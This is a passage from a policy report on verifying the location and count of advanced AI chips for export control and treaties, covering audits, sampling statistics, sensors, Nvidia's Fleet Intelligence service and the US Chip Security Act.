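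## Can inspections and external sensors replace trust in the chip?

An inspector eventually has to visit the data centre to check seals and enclosures, and can count the chips on the same visit. The inspector can do this without trusting the chips' keys, but needs a reliable list of the chips that should be there.

### From the factory ledger to the rack

Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, so a verifier could record every new chip before it leaves the plant. Chips already in use are harder to list because there are millions of them and nobody has kept a central record.

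An audit of the Malaysian data centre could then go like this:

1. At the factory, the verifier records each chip's serial number and public key.
2. An auditor compares the export licence, order and invoice with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving log.
3. The auditor works out how many chips should be on site. If 10,000 arrived and the operator sent 45 away for repair, 9,955 should be left.
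4. Before the visit, the operator sends a map of the racks, a list of serial numbers, and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors.
5. The inspectors pick chips at random from the ledger, find each one in its rack, and test it.
6. They photograph what they find and file any discrepancies for the next visit.

Much of this follows the procedure Avellar and Grunewald recommend. They note that BIS currently has no good figure for how many chips should be at a site, because its records add up past shipments and its record-keeping rules don't cover inventory logs. The exception is Data Center Validated End Users, a group of approved buyers who must keep such logs and report twice a year.

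The paperwork is the easiest part to fake. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that the nine people indicted in Taiwan, including an Nvidia senior manager and two Super Micro employees, allegedly helped forge documents. If so, a forger may work for the company whose ledger the verifier relies on.

Paperwork also gets harder to follow with each sale. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers and a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald think tracing every chip through this network is unfeasible, so they suggest tracing a random sample, mainly to confirm that US companies aren't selling directly to prohibited customers.

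### How many chips to check

Suppose a fraction *f* of the chips on the ledger are missing or replaced by fakes. A random check then has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on a genuine chip, and *n* checks in a row all do so with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one missing or fake chip is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 checks find at least one with a probability of about 95%.

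| Share missing or fake | Checks needed for a 95% chance | Chips involved at a site of 10,000 | Chips involved in a fleet of ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 | 10,000 |

The number of random checks needed to detect missing chips depends on the share that is missing and hardly at all on the size of the fleet, which makes sampling practical for large fleets. But 1% of ten million is 100,000 chips, far too many for a treaty verifier to overlook. To have a 95% chance of detecting that 5,000 of the ten million were missing, the verifier would need about 6,000 checks.

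The formula assumes a random sample. An inspector who picks machines from the racks will never pick a missing one, so the sample has to come from the ledger. Picking machines from the racks and looking them up in the ledger can instead reveal unregistered chips. The operator also mustn't learn the selection early, or it could borrow the chosen chips from another site.

Inspectors can save time by opening 38 servers and checking all eight GPUs in each, but these 304 checks are not independent if a smuggler removed whole servers. The GPUs in each server would then be either all present or all missing, so the inspection amounts to only 38 independent checks. If 1% of the servers are missing, the chance of finding a missing one is 32%, compared with 95% for 304 independent checks.

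The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every fake they check. If they recognise only a fraction *q* of the fakes, and every missing chip has a fake in its place, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *qf*)ⁿ. For 300 checks with 1% fakes, the chance of finding at least one is 78% if inspectors recognise half of the fakes and 26% if they recognise a tenth. If they can't recognise any, they will find none even if they check every chip in the building.

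### Testing more than the serial number

An inspector who only compares serial numbers may be close to that last case, because anyone can move a label to another machine. In the Super Micro case, the replicas had the manufacturer's own boxes and labels, according to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the people they meet against names received in advance, look for signs that someone has moved a label, and test whether the equipment works. For a stronger check, they suggest screening serial numbers first, then having a powered-on chip sign a challenge.

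This makes the inspection depend on the chip's key again, but an inspector in the room doesn't have to trust the key as much as a distant verifier does. The inspector can unplug the network cable, which stops an ordinary relay, and can give the machine a calculation too large for a laptop with a stolen key to finish in time. A different H200 with the stolen key could finish it, but a smuggler gains nothing by leaving behind a GPU as valuable as the one that went to China.

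Identity still matters because the operator could show inspectors the same GPU twice, in Malaysia on Monday and in Thailand on Thursday. Inspectors can prevent this by visiting both sites on the same day or by sealing each GPU after counting it.

The verifier could have the chips sent in instead of travelling to them. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24–48 hours to ship those chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. They rate this method as highly effective, the same rating they give inspections. Staff would need secure storage and training to recognise replicas and swapped labels, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

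The deadline is less strict than it sounds. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler on good terms with the buyer might get one chip back in time. Getting dozens back would be much harder, because the buyer would have to keep taking its servers apart.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that returns would hardly burden owners, who already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 GPUs would replace 45 a year, so recalling 300 from it would mean almost seven times its normal work. Recalling 300 from a fleet of ten million would be negligible. The study also suggests that the earlier example, in which an operator reported 3% of its chips dead, overstated how many missing chips smugglers could pass off as failures, although the study's rate is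 based on only about five replacements a year.

### Watching by camera

Video costs less than a visit and could cover the time between visits. The verifier can install fixed cameras or have the operator's staff carry a camera through the building. Avellar and Grunewald rate both as less effective than inspections, because an operator could stage the scene or replace the feed with AI-generated video. The auditor can make either harder by giving unexpected instructions, such as to open a particular server or hold up a code.

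They also want each fixed camera to sign its footage with a key stored in its hardware, and to be in view of another camera. An operator might extract this key, just as it might extract a GPU's, but a camera is simpler than a GPU and the verifier can choose its supplier. The cameras that the IAEA uses to watch nuclear material would be the best candidates, but Avellar and Grunewald say that these aren't commercially available.

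### Physical tracking or location checks by the chip

*Mechanisms to Verify* compares physical tracking with location checks that the chip takes part in, such as timed replies to landmarks. It assumes the cheater is a state that might spend billions of dollars to avoid detection.

| | Physical tracking | Location checks by the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Access the verifier needs | Entry to data centres, cameras, and joint control of the exits | A network connection to each chip |
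| Readiness in November 2024 | Technically possible straight away | At least two years away |
| What the verifier learns | Which building the chips are in, and much else about it | Possibly only the general area |
| Main way to cheat | Moving chips between visits or past the guards | Extracting the chip's private key |

According to the paper, existing chips, including the H100, are probably too insecure for this purpose. Even after a secure replacement is ready, factories need more than a year to make enough chips to account for most of the world's computing power. Physical tracking avoids that wait, but governments have to let foreign inspectors in. The paper cites as a precedent the START nuclear arms treaty, under which inspectors continuously monitored the exits of certain sites. It also suggests moving AI chips into a few data centres so that there are fewer exits to watch.

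Location checks and inspections complement each other, since location checks can run between inspections and inspectors can examine chips that no longer respond. Both depend on a complete ledger, so the paper treats securing the supply chain as essential.

### What sensors outside the chip can tell

External sensors could provide continuous evidence without a key inside the GPU. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which record a sample of the data that passes between chips or servers, and sensors for power, temperature and electromagnetic signals. They intend these mainly for checking what chips compute. For example, a data centre that draws more power than its declared work should need may also be doing other work.

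Sensors are much less useful for showing that every chip is present. An H100 draws up to 700 W, so 10,000 of them draw up to 7 MW. If the operator sells 100, the maximum falls by 70 kW, or 1%, which ordinary changes in workload could easily hide. The operator could also replace the missing load with 35 fan heaters of 2 kW each. A sensor on every GPU would reveal an inactive slot, but Baker and colleagues note that this could take millions of sensors. One sensor per rack would require far fewer, but would leave a larger margin of error.

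A power reading doesn't identify a GPU either, because another H100 doing the same work would draw about the same power. A network tap shows that certain data passed through a cable, but the GPU that produced the data could be elsewhere if the operator has another link to it. Taps are also of little use on encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the key. The best place for a tap would be directly between the GPUs, but Baker and colleagues expect that engineers would have to redesign the networking hardware to put one there.

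The more serious gap is that a verifier can install sensors only at sites it knows about. Satellites can help find others, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify*, they are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from ordinary ones. The paper suggests that searching for sites might work if the verifier only cared about those with more than 50,000 AI chips. At 700 W each, 50,000 H100s would draw 35 MW before cooling. A site with 1,000 would draw only 0.7 MW, and several such sites could work together over a network.

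Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem too. Avellar and Grunewald write that the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly because it then relied on inspecting particular facilities. The agency later began using a much wider range of information about each country.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues respond to such gaps by combining methods. They describe six "largely independent" layers of verification:

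- security features built into AI chips
- network taps
- power meters and similar sensors, together with re-running samples of the declared work
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Baker and colleagues say that each verification layer, if states fully implemented it, could verify compliance on its own. To do so, it would have to cover hidden chips as well as declared ones. Taps and sensors can't cover hidden chips, so they add a chain of custody, in which the verifier checks the location and owner of random samples of chips from manufacture until destruction. Tracking chips until they are destroyed would also make it harder for an operator to report a working GPU as dead and sell it.

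A verification system is only as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 99% of violations at declared sites but only 20% at hidden ones, a sensible cheater would build a hidden site and face a 20% risk of being caught.

How much six layers help depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each layer misses 30% of violations. If the failures are independent, all six miss a violation with probability 0.3⁶, or about 1 in 1,400. But if a common weakness defeats all the layers in 10% of cases, a cheater escapes at least 1 time in 10, and adding more layers with the same weakness doesn't reduce that risk.

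The technical layers share a weakness against hidden chips. A chain of custody starts with a list of the factories and what they make. The built-in layer, chips that refuse to do prohibited work, helps only if every factory includes the feature, so the verifier again has to find all the factories. If a state secretly made a batch of chips without the feature and kept it off the ledger, the batch would escape both checks, and nobody would install taps or sensors on it. Baker and colleagues concede that locked chips are only partly redundant with the other methods for this reason.

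The layers that rely on people also overlap. A state could weaken whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence all at once by restricting the secret to a small group of loyal, closely watched staff. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this tactic, but they also point out that the layers can strengthen one another, because keeping chips off a ledger or tampering with them takes people, any of whom might talk.

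The description "largely independent" therefore seems too strong for hidden chips, though it is more plausible for checking the work of chips the verifier already knows about. The proposal is a working paper without formal peer review.

### Do rivals need a chip they both trust?

A network tap contains chips of its own, so a rival state might worry that it is a spying device. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, open design and take a random sample of the devices apart. An argument that appeared in 2026 goes further and holds that rival states don't need any chip that both of them trust. Each side can use its own hardware, provided that both can inspect the simple optical parts in between:

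1. A glass splitter with no electronics copies the light in the cable that leaves a group of servers.
2. The verifier's device receives the copy and computes a hash of the data. Only the hash goes to the verifier.
3. Another splitter gives the operator a copy of the device's output. The operator's own computer computes the same hash and confirms that nothing else is leaving.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator has to produce the original data, because any other data would give a different hash.
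5. Computers belonging to each side examine the data in an isolated room at the site and release only a short verdict.

This is a good way to check a rival's computing without trusting the rival's GPUs. Neither side has to prove that an advanced chip contains no back door, which may be impossible, and the equipment could be added to existing data centres. A cheater would also have to fool the system every time, since a single detection would be enough to expose it.

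Hashing the traffic that passes through a splitter does much less to verify a chip's identity and location. The hash shows what data passed through a cable at a certain time but not which GPU produced it. Cameras, guards and inspections are still needed to make sure that no other cable or radio link bypasses the splitter. The method also works only if the verifier knows about every data centre that matters. If a state can build one in secret, the equipment in its declared data centres will not detect it. Rival states could therefore do without a mutually trusted chip, but they would still need a record of where the chips are that they all trust.

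### Access, secrecy and staff

Physical evidence requires more access than a signature. Avellar and Grunewald classify on-site inspections as invasive, video and random returns as relatively invasive, and timed location checks as not invasive. An inspector walking through a data centre can see how many chips a company has and how it connects them, information that competitors would want.

States have similar concerns, and a list of data centres could also serve as a list of military targets. Baker and colleagues consider this risk tolerable, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. They consider records of what the chips compute much more sensitive, because these could reveal the AI models. The host's staff could accompany inspectors at all times to keep them from spying, as in nuclear inspections.

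Inspecting one site is manageable. If a pair of inspectors needed 15 minutes per chip, 300 checks would take them 75 hours, or about two working weeks. Not counting travel, visiting 100 sites once a year would take about nine inspectors, and visiting them monthly would take more than 100 inspectors.

It is hard to estimate from official figures how many such visits BIS could make. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for the 2027 financial year, but that covers all of its export-control work. Avellar and Grunewald say that even this amount would not fully close the agency's resource gap, and they would reserve on-site inspections for high-risk exports. They estimate that running a network of landmarks would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year, which is far more than the earlier estimate for 36 landmarks but less than 3% of the requested budget.

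Private auditors could make more of the visits, but BIS has no system for accrediting them yet. It would also have to decide who chooses and pays them, since an auditor that depends on the operator for its next contract has a reason to inspect less carefully.

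## What do current laws and products rely on, and whom must users trust?

By December 2026, Nvidia and the US Congress were preparing to make overseas buyers show where their chips are. Nvidia had chosen to do this through Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for GPU owners. Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, under which the Commerce Department would choose the method.

### How Fleet Intelligence works

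A data-centre owner installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that houses Nvidia GPUs. The agent sends telemetry (readings such as temperature, power use, workload and errors) to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the owner sees the results on a dashboard. Nvidia has published the agent's source code and says the agent only reads data and doesn't change the server's settings. The service is free and became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

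Once a day, or whenever the owner asks, the agent also collects signed measurements from each GPU and sends them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or fail. This integrity check works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs. Owners can use Fleet Intelligence to monitor Hopper GPUs, such as the H100 and H200, but it doesn't attest them, even though the Remote Attestation Service has accepted H100s since 2023.

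This is a serious gap for export control, because Hsu and his company pleaded guilty to exporting H100s and H200s. Without a signature, Nvidia knows only what the agent reports about an H100, and the agent gets its information from other software on the operator's server. An operator who altered that software could make the agent list H100s that had already gone to China.

Telemetry from newer GPUs may have the same weakness, because Nvidia describes a signature only on the integrity measurements. An operator who can't forge a B200's attestation might still be able to fake its temperature readings.

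Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that the software for Nvidia's service can approximate a chip's location. The dashboard can group servers that share a physical or cloud location, but Nvidia doesn't explain in its introduction to the service where that information comes from or how accurate it is. If the owner types in the address, it could be false, and if Nvidia looks up the server's network address, an operator can make the chip appear to be in Malaysia by routing traffic through there.

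Network delay would be better evidence, but the agent could send a fast reply from a server in Kuala Lumpur while the operator forwarded the daily attestation to the GPU in Shenzhen. To rule this out, Nvidia would have to time a reply that only the GPU can produce.

### Nvidia's new requirement

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence at neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. The tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products" for BIS audits, according to the company's statement as quoted in Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*. Nvidia also said it would continue to check customers' sites after shipment.

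The announcement came a day before Jensen Huang was due to answer questions from three House committees. Bloomberg described it as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. That is a small share of the millions in use.

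TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* points out that Nvidia did not disclose how it would enforce the requirement or what penalties it would impose. Nvidia also did not name the companies affected, but Moran (2026), in *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs*, suggests that they could include IREN of Australia and Nebius of the Netherlands. IREN had already tried Fleet Intelligence before its general release, so the rule may change little for IREN. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says that only "some" overseas providers will have to use the tool, while the sentence Mint quotes has no such limit.

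It is also unclear what Nvidia will do about GPUs that never appear in the service. If a neocloud buys 10,000 B200s but installs the agent only on servers that house 9,500 of them, the dashboard can show 9,500 healthy GPUs every day. Only someone who compares the dashboard with the sales records will notice that 500 are missing, and those records are harder to assemble because Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and resellers.

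The requirement applies only to neoclouds, so a smuggler may also avoid it by buying as another kind of company. The company that bought the servers in the Super Micro case posed as their end user, and a shell company can claim to be in any business. Nvidia's strongest sanction is probably to stop selling to a customer that doesn't comply, but this wouldn't deter a company that plans to disappear instead of buying more GPUs later.

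### What the Chip Security Act would require

In June 2026 the bill's sponsor, the Michigan Republican congressman Bill Huizenga, proposed adding it to the annual defence bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). His text would require every advanced data-centre chip exported, or moved within or between foreign countries, to have a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism would have to provide a reliable way to verify whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other country that the Commerce Department adds.

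So the bill doesn't require anyone to find a chip's exact position. Showing that a chip is within 400 km of Kuala Lumpur would be enough, since no part of China is that close. But this check wouldn't detect that a Malaysian buyer had sold the chip to an unapproved company in the same city.

The text names three methods and lets Commerce accept others that give it "significant confidence". Each relies on different people:

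| Method | Whom Commerce would have to trust | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site | The auditors, and whoever keeps the list of chips | The operator moves chips between visits or shows replicas |
| Periodic statements from a company that all its chips are accounted for | The company and its staff | An employee sells chips and hides the loss |
| Timed replies to a trusted landmark | The chipmaker, and whoever runs the landmark | The operator relays replies or extracts a key |

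The bill calls the company statements "attestations", but they depend on trusting the company and are unrelated to the signed reports that GPUs produce. They can come from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary, or another body that Commerce considers reliable. A US company must show that it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. A large American cloud company with its own data centre in Malaysia could meet this requirement, but a server maker couldn't, because it gives up control of the chips when it sells them.

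The Commerce Department could require different methods in different regions or from different companies. For example, it might accept a statement from an American cloud company but require timed replies from a new neocloud nearby.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so an operator could prepare for them. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the point is sound. The smuggler who installed 2,400 chips in Malaysia for inspectors and then shipped them to China could have passed a periodic audit. However, the bill does not prevent Commerce from making audits unannounced, so the regulations could fix this without amending it.

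The landmark option has a similar gap. The text calls for "secure" software or firmware, but it doesn't require the timed reply to carry the chip's signature or specify who should run the landmarks. A rule without that signature requirement could accept a fast reply from a server whose GPUs had been removed.

### Deadlines and limits

If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have until late July 2027 to recommend methods to Congress, until late September to propose regulations, and until the end of the year to finalize them. The methods must be feasible on the day the bill becomes law. Commerce could then study improvements, with a first report due by the end of 2028, and would have up to two more years to require them, so stronger protections might not be compulsory until the end of 2030. According to Rehman, the May 2025 version of the bill set the first deadline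 at 180 days.

Some of the changes in June also weakened the bill. The March committee text that Rehman quotes required Commerce to make companies report any chip whose mechanism could not confirm that the chip was still outside a destination of concern, but under the June text Commerce "may" do so. Location checks produce leads, which are useless if nobody tells the regulator. Without a reporting requirement, a neocloud that lost contact with 100 GPUs might treat it as a network fault for months.

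The June text also lets Commerce keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Commerce could require anyone in the supply chain to provide this information. Such a record would be the central registry that IAPS recommends. Rehman argues that the registry should be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty.

Three kinds of chip would still be hard to cover. The requirements don't apply to chips inside the United States, so a smuggler could buy GPUs from an American reseller and ship them out secretly. Chips already abroad when the rules take effect need no mechanism until someone moves them. Chips from foreign competitors may fall outside US export rules. If foreign chips became common enough, Commerce could waive the bill's requirements, but only after finding that the requirements placed an undue burden on US companies and were inconsistent with national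 security, and that its other export-control powers had not solved the problem.

The bill says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. This doesn't ban kill switches, although supporters and critics sometimes describe it that way. The same clause covers location mechanisms that need physical changes to hardware, so the bill wouldn't direct Commerce to require tamper-responsive enclosures or new fingerprinting circuits. Chipmakers could still add them voluntarily. The clause doesn't remove Commerce's powers under other laws.

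The study of improvements could be the most useful part for anyone deciding how far to trust these methods, because Commerce would have to estimate the cost of tampering with chips or evading the checks on a large scale. No such public estimate exists for evading timed location checks or extracting keys on Nvidia's current GPUs.

### Progress through Congress

Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chip exports, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). The Trump administration had discussed the bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

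On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved including all three in the final defence package. People who spoke to Eastland for *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* said that he was the last lawmaker who needed to agree, that the bills had changed very little, and that they expected Congress to release the package within days. Both chambers still had to vote on it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

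Scott gave his approval shortly before his committee publicly questioned Huang about Nvidia's compliance with export controls. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*, Huang and then Nvidia's general counsel attended closed sessions with House committees on the two previous days. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who supports the bill, accused Huang of lying about what he knew of chips reaching China. After the hearing, Nvidia pointed to Fleet Intelligence as a "new piece of technology".

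Supporters of the Chip Security Act mainly cite the smuggling cases. FDD Action, a US advocacy group, urged House members in its *Action Alert* (2026) to vote for the bill as a way to detect and prevent smuggling. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, cited the charges in the Super Micro case, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. His committee had also concluded that DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its AI model.

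These cases are good evidence that checking labels and invoices doesn't work, but weaker evidence for this bill, because Commerce could satisfy it with periodic audits, and the Super Micro conspirators allegedly fooled auditors with replicas. Before Huang's hearing, Warren said any chip leaving the United States should carry a tag showing which country it goes to. The June text would allow such tags but doesn't require them.

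### Is tracking feasible, and what would it cost?

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a US trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Other technology companies also opposed it. *Tech* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's website, described significant industry opposition to all three chip bills in July.

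Bill Foster, the Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, gave a different account of Nvidia's view. He told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". His account is unconfirmed, because the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it. But Nvidia has since announced that it will require location checks at some of its customers, which it would be unlikely to do if it believed they were infeasible.

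The SIA's "untested" objection is stronger. A chipmaker can install software that reports a location when the operator cooperates, and Nvidia has done so on a large scale. But neither Foster's account nor Nvidia's figure of 100,000 GPUs shows whether the software still reports the true location when the operator controls the server, the network and the building. The first regulations could require a test of this, in which specialists try to relay replies from a chip they have moved.

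The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost the federal government about $12 million from 2026 to 2031, including $1 million in 2026. The remaining $11 million averages $2.2 million a year, slightly less than the lowest figure Avellar and Grunewald give for running a network of landmarks. The estimate therefore seems to leave little money for Commerce to do the checking itself, and companies would presumably bear most of the cost.

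That cost would depend on the method and the size of the site. Suppose an inspector's time costs $100 an hour and two inspectors spend 15 minutes on each chip. Checking 300 chips at a site with 10,000 would cost $15,000, or 0.005% of the $300 million that the chips cost at $30,000 each. At a site with only 100 chips, inspectors would have to check every one to make sure that none was missing. That would cost $5,000, or 0.17% of the chips' price, a share 33 times as large. Software checks would probably be cheaper for small sites, and a regulator has the most reason to check small, little-known buyers often.

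### Nvidia's position

Nvidia holds the root certificate, certifies each GPU, signs the firmware and publishes the measurements that a genuine GPU should produce. Its Remote Attestation Service determines whether a GPU passes. Nvidia also runs Fleet Intelligence, which reports the results and estimates each GPU's location.

But Nvidia also sells the chips, so a regulator that relied on Fleet Intelligence would depend on a company with a financial stake in the answer. If a GPU is missing, Nvidia may face an awkward investigation and lose a customer. A letter to Nvidia on the Senate Banking Committee's website lists several smuggling cases and asks about the accuracy of the company's public statements on diversion. Even an honest company might have a dishonest employee. Prosecutors in Taiwan have accused an Nvidia senior manager of helping to forge documents for smugglers.

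BIS could reduce this dependence without new hardware. It could send its own challenges, collect the GPU's signed report instead of Nvidia's verdict, and check the signature against its own register of public keys. It could also run the landmarks. An Nvidia employee who wanted to hide a missing GPU would then have to forge a signature. Without these checks, changing a dashboard entry might be enough. BIS would still rely on Nvidia to have installed the keys honestly and to publish the right reference measurements, but BIS can investigate Nvidia and penalise the company for lying.

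A foreign government has no such power over Nvidia. If China used the same system to check American data centres under a treaty, a US company would hold the keys used to verify whether the United States was complying. Building a second system on Chinese certificates wouldn't solve the problem, since the Americans would then have to trust China's chipmakers. Each side could instead issue its own certificate for every chip after delivery, but a certificate can't reveal a hidden function in the silicon or a secret copy of the original key.

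Chinese authorities have asked whether Nvidia's chips contain back doors. Nvidia replied in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025), and argued that such features would give hackers a way in. The denial is plausible, because Nvidia would lose customers around the world if someone found a hidden kill switch. But outsiders can't confirm it, because Nvidia doesn't document how its security processors work and nobody knows how to image an advanced chip fully without destroying it.

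### Reporting a location is not disabling a chip

Arguments about location checks often run together several things that a manufacturer or regulator might do to a chip:

| Action | What happens to a chip smuggled to Shenzhen |
|---|---|
| Location reporting | It keeps computing, and a missing or late reply gives investigators a lead |
| Revoking its certificate | It keeps computing but can no longer pass attestation |
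| Geofencing | It slows down or stops because it can't show that it is in a permitted place |
| A kill switch | It stops when someone sends a command |

Fleet Intelligence's agent only reads and reports data, so it couldn't act as a kill switch, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* (2025) describes the service as not having one. Location checks that time a chip's replies to landmarks don't require a kill switch either. The chip signs a number and sends it back, and it keeps working whatever the check finds.

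Nvidia's argument about hackers is therefore strong against kill switches but much weaker against location checks. A hacker who gained control of a kill switch could shut down thousands of GPUs at once. Breaking into a location service could let the hacker learn where the GPUs are or falsify the record, which is harmful but leaves them running. However, new firmware for timed replies could introduce flaws, so outsiders should be able to inspect it.

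Whether a chip that only reports information could later be disabled depends partly on who controls its updates. Nvidia signs the firmware that its GPUs load, so it could add a disabling function in a later version. An owner who distrusted Nvidia could normally refuse the update. But a GPU's attestation key depends on its firmware, and a regulator may reject old versions that have known flaws. An owner who had to pass attestation to keep a licence would then have to install whatever version Nvidia and the regulator required. A foreign buyer can therefore reasonably worry about a future kill switch even if the chip has none now.

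One safeguard would be to publish the part of the firmware that answers challenges and let owners confirm, before installing an update, that nothing else has changed. Nvidia has taken a step toward this by publishing the code of the Fleet Intelligence agent, but the agent isn't the GPU's firmware. Owners would also need to check that the published code matches the version Nvidia signed.

A location check needs only a short signed reply, but the agent also sends Nvidia figures on power, errors and how busy each GPU is. A competitor could use these figures to learn when a company was training a large model. Governments may also object to their companies sending such data abroad, and the June text requires Commerce to clarify how its rules would apply in countries with data-localisation or privacy laws. A regulator could avoid much of this dispute by making everything except the signed reply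 optional.

### Who would keep the fingerprint records?

A physical fingerprint would remove the need to trust a key inside the chip, but someone would have to measure every GPU and keep a secret registry of the results. Neither Nvidia's description of Fleet Intelligence nor the June text of the bill mentions such a registry. Nvidia would be the obvious candidate to create it because it has access to the chips before they are sold. Whoever created it could leak the unused seeds, and an operator who obtained them could answer checks on a chip that was no longer there.

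Secrecy also makes disputes harder to settle. If a GPU fails a signature check, its owner can show the signature and public key to an independent expert, who can repeat the calculation. The expert couldn't do the same for a failed fingerprint check, because only the record-keeper has the original measurement. The owner would have to take the keeper's word that the GPU's reply didn't match, even if the keeper had made a mistake or altered the record.

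The keeper could solve part of this by publishing a commitment for each seed before the sale:

commitment = Hash(seed, recorded response, random number)

Nobody can learn anything useful about the response from the hash, because only the keeper knows the random number. After using a seed, the keeper discloses all three values, and anyone can confirm that they produce the published hash. This does little harm because the verifier never reuses a seed. If the operator had signed its reply, an expert could then compare it with the original record. The keeper could no longer change a record to make an honest operator fail, although it could still have enrolled the wrong chip at the start.

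Two rival states could also keep separate records. Each would measure the chips with its own seeds, and each day's challenge would come at random from one state's set or the other's. An operator who bribed someone for one state's complete records, but couldn't forge responses to the other's challenges, would have a 1 in 2 chance of answering correctly on any given day and a 1 in 128 chance of doing so every day for a week. Enrolment would take twice as long if each state recorded enough seeds for daily checks, and Nvidia would have to let inspectors from both states measure the chips before delivery.
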